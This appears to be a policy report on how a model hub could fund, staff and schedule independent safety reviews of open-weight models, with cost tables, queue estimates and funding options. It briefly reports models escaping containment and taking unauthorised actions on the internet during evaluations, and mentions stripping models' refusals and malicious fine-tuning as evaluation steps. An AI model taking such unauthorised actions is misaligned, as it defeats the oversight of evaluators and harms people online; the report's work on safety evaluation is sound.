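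A hub could supply the servers as well, but it would then hold the infrastructure authority. An evaluator that depended on servers owned by Hugging Face, and ultimately Nvidia, might hesitate to fail an Nvidia model. Adan and colleagues treat resources as the evaluator's own if the provider can't withdraw them at will during the funded period. So the hub could promise in writing to provide the servers for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator found.

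### What would make an evaluator trustworthy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for outside scrutiny of AI developers, in which auditors would use non-public information to verify companies' safety and security claims. Several of its authors work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they have an interest in the idea, though the paper lists conflicts of interest among the problems to solve.

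The plan has four levels of assurance. At the first, which represents the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The second requires more private information and a broader look at the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do audits at the top two levels. A hub therefore can't demand proof that a developer hasn't deceived the evaluator, but it can remove one of the easiest ways to deceive them by demanding the exact files.

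Much of the plan concerns whole companies, including how they use models internally and protect their secrets. A hub needs something narrower, a verdict on one set of weights. Several of the proposed safeguards would still work in a contract between a hub and an evaluator:

- The evaluator discloses its financial ties to the developer, the hub and their competitors. Staff wait for a set period before moving between the evaluator and a company whose models it judges.
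- The hub chooses the evaluator and uses standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient one.
- The evaluator chooses the tests and the criteria. The developer can correct factual errors but can't change the conclusions.
- The public report says which files the evaluator tested, how it dealt with refusals, how hard it tried and how confident it is. Hazardous details go only to people who need them.
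- The verdict states the conditions under which it stops being valid.

The last item works differently for open weights. Brundage and colleagues worry that a company may change its system within weeks of an audit. Published weights stay the same, but people may build better tools for the model or fine-tune it in ways the evaluator didn't try. The hub could withdraw an outdated verdict and stop applying it to new derivatives, though it couldn't recall the original model.

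After the escapes of 2026, the evaluator also has to show that it can contain the models it tests. It needs enough time and computing power to change its approach when a test goes wrong. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, already calls for this and for evaluators to be free to choose their methods and how they present their results.

### Rules that might reach a hub

Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best, which would cover leading Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. But they mainly want to spread auditing through government purchasing and insurance, which a Chinese developer that gives away its weights might be able to ignore, unlike a company that wants American government contracts. Their plan is also for auditing developers, not hubs.

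Legislators in California (SB 813 and AB 1405) and Illinois (SB 315) have also considered bills on AI auditors and audits. Rules about who may audit, or when a developer needs an audit, don't by themselves require a hub to wait for the result before publishing a model. A state would also find it hard to enforce an audit requirement against a company in Beijing that does no business in the state and only posts files online.

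Hugging Face could use its terms to require an evaluator's report from anyone who wanted to upload a model above a certain capability level, including developers in China. It could enforce this only by refusing to host the model, and the developer could still publish it elsewhere. The hub would therefore have a practical reason to choose evaluators that developers in several countries would accept.

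### Whether accreditation would show skill

A hub has no easy way to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialties, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They compare this body to the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Accreditation may certify procedure instead of skill. An inspector can easily check that an evaluator disclosed its funding, kept records and wrote its report in the right format, but would find it much harder to check that its biologists would notice a missing step in a virus protocol, or that its engineers drew out a model's full capabilities. An accredited evaluator could follow every rule and still clear a dangerous model after a weak test. A hub might then read the report less carefully than it would have read one from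 an unaccredited evaluator, because it trusted the accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues share this concern and say that auditing must not become a "checkbox exercise". They also want the number of auditors to grow rapidly. This makes the problem harder, because most of the people who could judge an evaluator's skill are already doing evaluations.

Accreditation could test evaluators' skill directly. An examiner could give an evaluator an unnamed model that others have already measured thoroughly and see whether the evaluator reaches a similar score. The examiner could also plant a fault, such as a wrong chat template, and see whether the evaluator notices. In biology, the evaluator could grade a set of answers from a model that experienced virologists had already checked in a laboratory using harmless organisms.

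Such exams would be expensive to prepare, and evaluators might learn to recognise the models. They also couldn't show how an evaluator would handle a capability nobody had seen before. But a hub could start without waiting for an official programme, by asking two evaluators to test the same model separately and comparing their reports before relying on either.

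## The compute cost and delay of a review

Having two evaluators test the same model would roughly double the bill, so a hub needs to know what one review costs and how long it takes. The cost has five parts:

cost = (tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token) + (GPUs × hours × hourly rate) + fine-tuning + (expert hours × hourly pay) + any trial with people

The judge can pay to run a model by hiring GPUs, the chips that run large models, or by the token if a company already offers the model online. But a pre-hosting check has to cover the exact files and what people could make of them with further training, so the judge would normally hire GPUs for the new model and buy tokens only for the closed models it uses as a comparison.

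### A worked example

UK AISI usually tests a model on the cyber range The Last Ones with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or one billion in all. In July 2026, it put the cost of one such attempt at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten attempts would cost about $850, $460 or $12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid a different amount.

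Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, roughly estimates the cost of Mythos Preview at a few hundred dollars an attempt. Crosley also discusses a much higher figure of $12,500, which the writer Drew Breunig got by charging all 100 million tokens at the model's output price of $125 per million. That overstates the cost because an AI agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so most of the tokens in a long run are input, which is cheaper. CAISI allows for this in some of its token budgets by counting output in full, new input at 23% and all input at a further 2%.

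Renting GPUs costs far more. The largest open models have about 2.78 trillion parameters, which take up 2.78 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 35 of them. Servers usually hold eight GPUs, so the judge would need five servers, or 40 GPUs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses a rate of $2.50 an hour for an H100. Three weeks is 504 hours, so the rental would cost 40 × 504 × $2.50 = $50,400. The cost would roughly double if the judge ran the model at two bytes per parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters, at one byte each, would fit on one server, which would cost about $10,000 for three weeks.

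The judge also has to remove the model's refusals. Anthropic's team, which had never done this before, spent about 2,200 GPU-hours and $4,400 removing them from GLM-5.3, according to Crosley. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200.

The cost of malicious fine-tuning depends on the budget of the attacker the judge imitates. OpenAI assumed a budget in the millions of dollars for its gpt-oss study. The example below assumes $100,000, plus five staff for three weeks at $250,000 a year each.

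| Part of the review | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one closed model on The Last Ones | One billion tokens at Opus 4.6's rate | $850 |
| Running the new model | 40 H100s for three weeks | $50,400 |
| Removing refusals | 2,200 GPU-hours | $4,400 |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Chosen budget | $100,000 |
| Staff | Five people for three weeks | $72,100 |
| Total | | About $228,000 |

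Tokens account for less than half a percent of the total cost. The fine-tuning budget affects the cost most. Without it, the review would cost about $128,000, and with a budget of $2 million, it would cost over $2.1 million. A hub that asks for quotes should therefore specify the attacker it has in mind, including the attacker's fine-tuning budget, or the quotes will be for very different reviews.

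The total leaves out the cost of secure storage, building the tests, and any trial with people. Repeating the $1.9 million laboratory trial of novices would cost more than eight times as much as everything in the table.

### What testers have paid

Most published costs are for tests of ordinary work, but some of those tests are as long and complicated as a cyber test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, cost about $40,000 to run, according to Hugging Face. That paid for 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of about $500 per model on each benchmark. Running everything eight times for more reliable results would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 for one pass, including $1,320 for another model to grade the work.

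A tester can spend a lot and still do a poor job. In one comparison on web-browsing tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. A hub should ask what the tester spent the money on, especially how many attempts the model had and how much the tester improved its tools.

Testers can save money by running fewer tasks. With some question-and-answer benchmarks, they can get nearly the same ranking of models using a hundredth of the computing, but they can shrink agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The method for agents keeps the tasks that models have passed 30% to 70% of the time. This is a poor way for a hub to save money, because it drops the tasks that almost no model can do, which are the ones that would show that a new model was unusually dangerous.

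Cutting token budgets also saves little money and can miss some of what a model can do. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost roughly $3,500, which is little compared with the cost of renting the servers.

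Token costs could matter more as tests get longer. The Decoder reports that UK AISI found agents need far more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a one-week task. If a harder range took five billion tokens per attempt, ten attempts would cost $23,000 at GLM-5.2's rate.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) tracked the cost of running AI models on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell, mostly by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The best model can cost more to run even as each score gets cheaper to reach, because better models tend to be larger and use more tokens. For example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better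 score takes 100 times as many, the best score costs ten times as much.

The range of 3 to 18 is wide, and only a few models set a record on each benchmark during that time. The study also left out the newest long agent tests, which may behave differently. If the $850 comparison in the example followed the same trend, it would cost between $2,550 and $15,300 a year later.

The cost of reaching a given score is falling, which is more encouraging for a hub. If an open-weight model matches a closed one from six months earlier, running it on the same test should cost roughly a third to a half of what the closed model cost at the time. But the hub would lose some of that saving if it needed harder tests by the time the open-weight model arrived.

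New tests may be the biggest expense. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cyber benchmark, using serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, the company's chief executive, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test once its details became public.

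### How long reviews take

| Review | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI on Kimi K3, cyber only | 7 days | From the model's launch online to published results |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, broader | 22 days | From release to a completed assessment |
| CAISI on GLM-5.3, cyber only | 34 days | From the model's launch online to published results |
| Outside testers on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | A week or less | Access before release |
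| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days | Access that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations |

These times are not directly comparable. The first three are elapsed times, and the institutes may have been busy with other work for part of them. CAISI took another nine days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, so the public report took 31 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after its launch, so CAISI's report came about 20 days after the weights. The Kimi K3 review was the quickest because CAISI and UK AISI ran only a few cyber tests.

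The last two times, from Charnock and colleagues, are periods of access, and testers might want longer. Some testers told Axios that they now get days of access instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. A judge with its own copy of the weights would avoid that limit but might need several days to get the model running properly.

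Three weeks seems a reasonable estimate for a review of cyber and biology risks that uses existing tests. That might not be enough for serious fine-tuning, and it certainly wouldn't be enough to build a new cyber range or run a laboratory trial.

### Queues

A model may also have to wait for its review to start. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the mean time from submission to verdict is

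mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

where capacity is the number of reviews a team can finish in a week and arrivals is the number of models submitted. Suppose a team can finish one review a week. With 0.8 arrivals a week, a verdict takes 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 weeks on average. With 0.9 arrivals, it takes 10. The review itself accounts for only one of those weeks. The team has enough capacity overall, but models sometimes arrive close together, and a team with little spare time takes a long while to catch up.

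The formula assumes that one team reviews one model at a time, in order of arrival. It treats model arrivals as random and independent, with a steady average rate. Review times are also treated as random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The formula also assumes that nobody withdraws a model because of the wait, and that the queue has been running long enough for the average wait to stop changing.

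Real reviews would break some of these assumptions. If every review took exactly a week, the average time would fall from 5 weeks to 3 at 0.8 arrivals a week, and from 10 to 5.5 at 0.9. If developers tended to release models in bursts, perhaps to answer a competitor, the waits would be longer. If each review took three weeks, finishing one a week would require three teams working in parallel, and the average time at 0.8 arrivals a week would be a little over six weeks.

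Fifteen notable open-weight models were released in four weeks, or almost four a week, so a single team that reviewed one a week would fall further behind every week. If the hub screened the models first and sent the team only three of the 15, the team would receive 0.75 a week, and a verdict would take four weeks on average. If the hub sent four, the team would receive models as fast as it could review them, and the queue would have no stable length. The hub's rule for choosing models therefore affects the delay at least as much as the testers' speed does.

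At 0.8 arrivals a week, raising capacity by 20%, from 1 review a week to 1.2, would halve the average time from 5 weeks to 2.5. The team would then be idle a third of the time, which may look wasteful to its funders.

An interruption can delay reviews long after it ends. Crosley reports that UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after models took unauthorised actions on the internet, which it disclosed on 4 August 2026, and that on 1 October it said it was resuming most of its evaluation work. If a hub's only judge stopped for eight weeks while 0.8 models a week kept arriving, six or seven would be waiting when it restarted. If it then reviewed one model a week, 0.2 more than arrived, it would take about 32 weeks to clear the backlog.

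At the prices in the worked example, reviewing 0.8 models a week would cost about $6.5 million a year for computing and fine-tuning. Three teams of five would add $3.75 million in staff costs. The total of roughly $10 million about equals CAISI's annual budget.

### The four judges compared

| Judge | Cost of a review | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lowest extra cost, since it already has the model running | Little, if it tests while finishing the model |
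| Hub staff | Low for a few public benchmarks; for a full review, the hub would also have to hire specialists | Days for a first screening |
| Government AI institute | Close to the worked example, with good access to closed models for comparison | One to five weeks in the published cases, possibly after a wait |
| Independent evaluator | Close to the worked example, plus a fee; about double for two evaluators | Probably one to four weeks once it has access |

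The developer has less of an advantage in the most expensive work. It pays about as much as anyone else for the GPUs used in malicious fine-tuning, though it saves some time because its engineers know the model. A small developer may not have these advantages. A university group that trained a model on a borrowed cluster, for example, could have lost access to the machines by the time a hub asked for tests.

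Hub staff could screen models cheaply. Testing even one of the largest models on 40 rented GPUs for three days costs $7,200, and three days may be enough to run a public benchmark if the software works. This would be worth the money because every model the hub can safely clear shortens the queue for a full review.

Institutes and independent evaluators would spend similar amounts on computing. Sending either of them 5.56 terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit connection should take about 12 hours. Agreeing on access and security could easily take longer, so the hub should settle those terms before it has a model to send. An evaluator under contract can promise a date, but can meet it only if the hub limits how many models it sends or pays for spare staff. An institute can move a model to the front of its queue, but it can also move the model back if a minister wants something else tested.

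### What a short review leaves out

Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems. In that time, testers can run public benchmarks and reuse existing prompts, but they usually have no time to design new tests, build tools suited to the model or rerun failed tests. Ghanem says UK AISI turned to automated tests early on, partly because it had so little time with models before release. A judge short of time will probably favour tests that a program can mark, so biology tests that need an expert to mark them are likely to be cut back first.

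A longer review isn't always more thorough. CAISI took about three times as long to review GLM-5.2 as to review Kimi K3, but neither assessment reports testing the model after malicious fine-tuning. A hub should therefore agree with the reviewer on the tests as well as the deadline.

The judge can speed up some of the work without losing anything. Attempts on a cyber range don't depend on each other, so the judge can run them at the same time on more GPUs. Hiring 80 GPUs for ten and a half days costs the same as hiring 40 for three weeks. Reading transcripts, fixing broken tests and judging biology answers are much harder to speed up because they take expert time. More experts can help, but few are available.

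A short review is least useful for approving a model that looks about as strong as the best models already available, because another week of testing might reveal something the first week missed.

Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so in a longer review, the version that testers received 20 business days earlier may be quite different from the final one. A hub could prevent this by requiring testers to review the exact files it will host, but a developer that fixed a harmless bug in the third week might then have to repeat part of the review.

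### What delay costs researchers and small developers

Delay can hurt the people a check is meant to protect. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach after commercial models' safeguards blocked their logs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, one day before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. If the company had waited for that assessment before hosting the model, its staff couldn't have downloaded it from the hub in time. They might have got it directly from Z.ai, but a small security company without contacts there would have had to use a weaker model.

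A delay of a few weeks also takes up much of the time that a model is the best one available. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot had promised the weights of the more cyber-capable Kimi K3 by 27 July, 41 days later. A 31-day wait would have left GLM-5.2 ten days on the hub before Kimi K3 was due.

Large developers can earn money while they wait. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online before publishing its weights, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3 while it finished its safety work. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* also describes Z.ai's delay. A small developer without servers may have nothing to offer until the hub publishes its files. In five weeks without users, it could miss a funding round or a customer's deadline, even if its model turns out to be harmless. A fast first screening would spare most small developers the long wait,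 because few of them make models that rival the strongest ones.

For researchers, the number of files can be a bigger problem than the length of a single review. The non-profit EleutherAI published 154 intermediate versions of each of its 16 Pythia models, or 2,464 sets of weights, so that others could study how models change during training. Reviewing them separately, at one a week, would take about 47 years. A hub would have to review such a family as a whole, by testing its strongest members and applying the result to the rest.

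## Who would pay

At about $228,000 a review, checking the strongest new open-weight models would cost roughly $10 million a year. That isn't much for the AI industry, but nobody has an obvious reason to provide it. People download models from a hub for free, and the people a misused model might harm have no part in the upload. Developers, the hub, taxpayers or donors could pay, or companies could contribute to a common fund. Whoever pays gains some say over which models the judge tests and how thoroughly.

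### A fee for developers

The simplest arrangement is to charge whoever uploads the model. The same fee would mean very different things to different uploaders.

One fee would be about 0.2% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Nvidia took in $215.9 billion in its last full financial year, according to Business Chief's *Jensen Huang Steers NVIDIA to Record US$215.9bn Revenue*. UK AISI's research grants, which the UK government set at up to £200,000 a project, are a useful guide to a university group's budget. Some academic groups have much more. The UK government announced that two new British AI laboratories will share up to £60 million over six years, or about £5 million a year each. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model for four hours on one rented H100 spends about $10.

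| Uploader | Money available | What a $228,000 fee amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $215.9 billion a year in revenue | 33 seconds of revenue |
| Z.ai | $105 million a year in revenue | 0.2% of a year's revenue |
| Large public AI laboratory | About £5 million a year | 3.5% of a year's funding |
| University group with one grant | Up to £200,000 | 88% of the grant |
| Hobbyist with a derivative | About $10 of computing | 22,800 times the cost of making the model |

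The exchange rate used for the British figures is $1.30 to the pound. The fee would be a noticeable expense even for the large public laboratories. Each has £2 million for at least ten doctoral students, and one review would cost nearly as much as one student.

A large developer could pass a flat review fee on to the customers of its online service. A university group would have to ask its funder, which is often the state, so taxpayers would often pay. Most hobbyists would not upload their models, so the fee would keep many harmless models off the hub without anyone having reviewed them.

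The hub could avoid most of this by charging only for models that its own screening marks as possibly dangerous, and by applying the original model's verdict to ordinary derivatives for free. But developers would have a reason to make their models look weak in the screening, because a high score would lead to a bill as well as a delay. A university group that made an unexpectedly strong model would also get a bill it couldn't pay.

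Another option is to spread the cost over everyone who uploads a model. The hub gains about 2,500 models a day, so charging $11 for each would raise $10 million a year if people kept uploading at the same rate, though they probably wouldn't. Someone who posted 20 compressed versions of a model would pay $220, while Moonshot would pay $11 for a review costing 20,000 times as much.

### The hub's own revenue

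Hugging Face could pay for the reviews itself, but it isn't a very large business. When Nvidia announced the purchase, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's revenue was running at roughly $150 million a year. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* gives a range of $100 million to $150 million, up from about $50 million in 2024. Reviews costing $10 million would take 7% to 10% of current annual revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company described itself as nearing profitability, so the extra cost could leave it with a loss.

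Most of this revenue comes from cloud services for AI development teams, such as private versions of the hub and servers for running models, according to SiliconANGLE. If the hub raised its prices to fund checks, those customers would be paying to check models that other people upload for free. They might accept this if they used those models.

Nvidia and Hugging Face expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, so there is no revenue figure from after the purchase yet. Nvidia could easily afford $10 million a year for the reviews, since it takes in that much revenue about every 24 minutes. It may also have a commercial reason to pay. The Energy Mag reports a warning that government restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models could hurt the business, and the reviews would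 be a cheap way to make restrictions less likely. But Nvidia would also be paying for verdicts on its own models and its competitors'.

A hub that pays for reviews can save money by sending fewer models to the judge. It would be most tempted to skip a popular model from a developer it wanted to keep, or a model just below its threshold for a full review. It could guard against this by publishing its review rules and the screening scores, so that outsiders could see which models it had skipped.

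### Public money

Governments already pay for much of the testing of open-weight models. The American budget is small, though sources differ slightly on its size. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by officials at CAISI's parent agency, gives a starting point of $11 million and requests $28 million for fiscal 2027.

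That increase would more than cover $10 million of reviews for hubs, if CAISI chose to spend it that way. But the same request would cut the parent agency's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so part of the money for reviews could come from other government science, even if taxpayers paid no more in total.

Congress has discussed larger sums. In June, a House committee approved a bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give CAISI $20 million a year. Obernolte thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew how much it would need. In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that a House AI bill he had co-written would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Republicans hope to pass it before Democrats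 take control of the House on 3 January.

UK AISI gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, so it may not have to rent all the GPUs a review requires. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though AFP doesn't say over how many years.

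UK AISI's budget is nearly £1 a year for each person in Britain, while CAISI's is about three cents for each American. Both institutes' published results help hubs and computer users everywhere, including in countries that contribute nothing. This makes it harder to persuade any one government to pay for a steady stream of reviews, especially of models that few of its own citizens use.

A government that pays can decide what its institute studies. Gates and Szakal list "analyzing frontier PRC models" among the purposes of the extra money, along with helping America dominate foreign competitors. Chinese models would probably get plenty of attention. An American or European model of similar strength might get less, and a small developer's model might get none.

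The government can also decide what the public learns. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. CAISI did publish results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the ban can't have covered every assessment. A hub's written agreement with an institute would therefore have to guarantee that the hub receives the verdict.

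More money may not buy more reviews quickly. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told Congress that it's hard to recruit testers who could earn more in private companies. A shortage of testers could let models be released before their reviews are finished under the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026. The bill would require developers to let the National Security Agency review powerful models within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

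Governments can also hire outside testers, as the European Commission is allowed to do. This could help them find specialists who don't want to become civil servants, though they would compete with everyone else for the same few evaluators.

### Philanthropy

Charitable donors pay for some of the most independent testing. The Audacious Project, a funding programme at the conference organisation TED, made what RAND calls a major philanthropic commitment to Canary, RAND's joint project with METR. RAND also contributes some of its own discretionary research money.

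Donors pay for such a project and influence it mainly at the start, when they decide what to fund. After that, an evaluator with a grant is fairly secure. Adan and colleagues count philanthropic grants as resources the evaluator controls, but credits from an AI company as only partly under its control, because the company may be able to withdraw them.

New models would still need reviewing after a grant ended. Donors may also prefer to fund new testing methods rather than routine reviews. Canary largely aims to develop methods and tools, which a hub's judge could use, but somebody else would still have to pay the staff who used them.

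Evaluators are also small enough for one lost grant to matter. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research has 15 to 20, and the whole field of independent and government safety testing has only a few hundred. Reviewing 0.8 models a week would take three teams of five, about as many people as work at Apollo Research. If a donor paid for those teams and then lost interest, the hub would have to find another funder quickly or host models unchecked.

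Philanthropy seems best suited to work nobody else will pay for, such as developing biology tests or checking other judges' verdicts. It could also cover fees for university groups, which would cost much less than funding the whole system.

### An industry levy

Under a levy, many companies pay into a fund that pays for the reviews. The fund can cover the review of a model whose developer contributed nothing, which a system based on fees can't do. For example, the judge could still test a model from a Chinese developer that refused to pay, or a surprisingly strong model produced by volunteers.

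Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could expand outside testing substantially. How much it would raise depends mostly on which companies pay. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $105,000 from Z.ai and $150,000 from Hugging Face, each less than the cost of one review. The same levy on Nvidia would raise $216 million, over 20 times what the reviews would cost. A levy that included chip companies could therefore have a very low rate, and their customers would pay most of it through slightly higher prices. A levy on open-weight developers alone would need a much higher rate and might discourage them from publishing weights at all.

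Large contributors would expect seats on the fund's board. Companies that sell closed models could then push for slow, strict reviews of the open models that compete with them, while chip companies might want quick, lenient ones. Scott Bessent's proposed self-regulatory body would have the same problem. Most board members would need to come from outside the industry, and the board shouldn't decide individual cases.

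A recent British arrangement resembles a voluntary version of this. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to the government's biosecurity initiative, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government is putting in £165 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Credits cost a developer less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity, and the government can't use them to pay a virologist's salary. They would help a hub's judge run closed models for comparison, but that is one of the cheapest parts of a review.

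### When the developer chooses and pays the judge

Brundage and colleagues say that AI evaluators generally get their funding from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. The payments create a conflict of interest even when everyone is honest. Suppose a developer with a release date to meet can choose between two evaluators, and it avoids the one known for trying harder to find dangerous capabilities. The stricter evaluator loses business, and both learn that they can please clients by testing less thoroughly, without falsifying anything. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

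Evaluators that take no money can face similar pressure, because they need access to the developer's next model. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) points out that AI companies can limit the access they give outside evaluators or stop using them. A hub could remove much of this pressure by supplying the model files itself.

One remedy is for the hub to assign evaluators at random. If one of four qualified evaluators is too lenient, a developer that can choose will pick that one every time, but a random draw gives it only a one-in-four chance. The hub has to stop developers from withdrawing a model after a bad draw and resubmitting it, because three draws would raise the chance of getting the lenient evaluator at least once to 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%. Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. There may be enough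 for cyber risk, but so few organisations can judge biological risk that a developer could often guess which one it would get.

When developers' payments are pooled, an evaluator that fails a model still gets paid, and the developer can't threaten to take its money elsewhere. But the evaluator depends on whoever manages the pool. If the managers care mostly about cost or speed, all the evaluators may become more lenient together, which would be harder to notice than one evaluator favouring one client.

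Fixed fees prevent evaluators from winning work with cheaper, weaker tests and developers from paying more for lenient ones. But an evaluator paid a fixed $228,000 could skip the $100,000 of malicious fine-tuning and keep the money. Evaluators would also avoid the largest and most awkward models, since those cost more to test. The hub could fix the fee for staff time and pay computing bills separately, once the evaluator proved it had used the computing on the model.

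These remedies work best together, since random assignment does little good if the developer can still negotiate the fee. None of them detects careless work, so the hub should also pay a second evaluator to repeat some reviews. Repeating one in ten, chosen at random after the first verdict, would add about 10% to the cost and give every evaluator a reason to be thorough.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. This makes sense for a company that runs a closed model and might have to compensate victims, but less sense for open weights. If investigators can't tell which downloaded model a criminal used, few victims will be able to claim against its developer, so the insurer will have little reason to pay for a careful review. Evidence on all these ways of paying is limited, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend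 any particular one.

### Would fees drive models to other hubs?

One objection to charging developers is that they will use a hub that doesn't charge. The hub that charges would lose users, and the models would reach the public unchecked. Similarly, after Civitai banned models of real people, thousands of those models moved to Hugging Face.

The objection is strong against a flat fee, which would give almost every small uploader a reason to leave, but much weaker against a fee that only large developers pay. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to Fortune, and a company like Z.ai would probably pay 0.2% of its revenue to reach them. A levy weakens the objection further, because a developer within reach of the law would still owe the levy after moving to another hub.

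Some developers would leave even if the review were free, because they didn't want the delay or feared the verdict. The hub would have to decide whether to host their models without a review.

Even if a developer left the hub, its models could still end up there. If Moonshot published its next model only on a Chinese site, someone else could copy it to Hugging Face within hours. That person couldn't pay $228,000 for a review, and Moonshot would have no reason to. The hub would have to refuse the copy or pay for the review itself. Reviewing ten such models a year would cost about $2.3 million, or 1.5% of the hub's current revenue.
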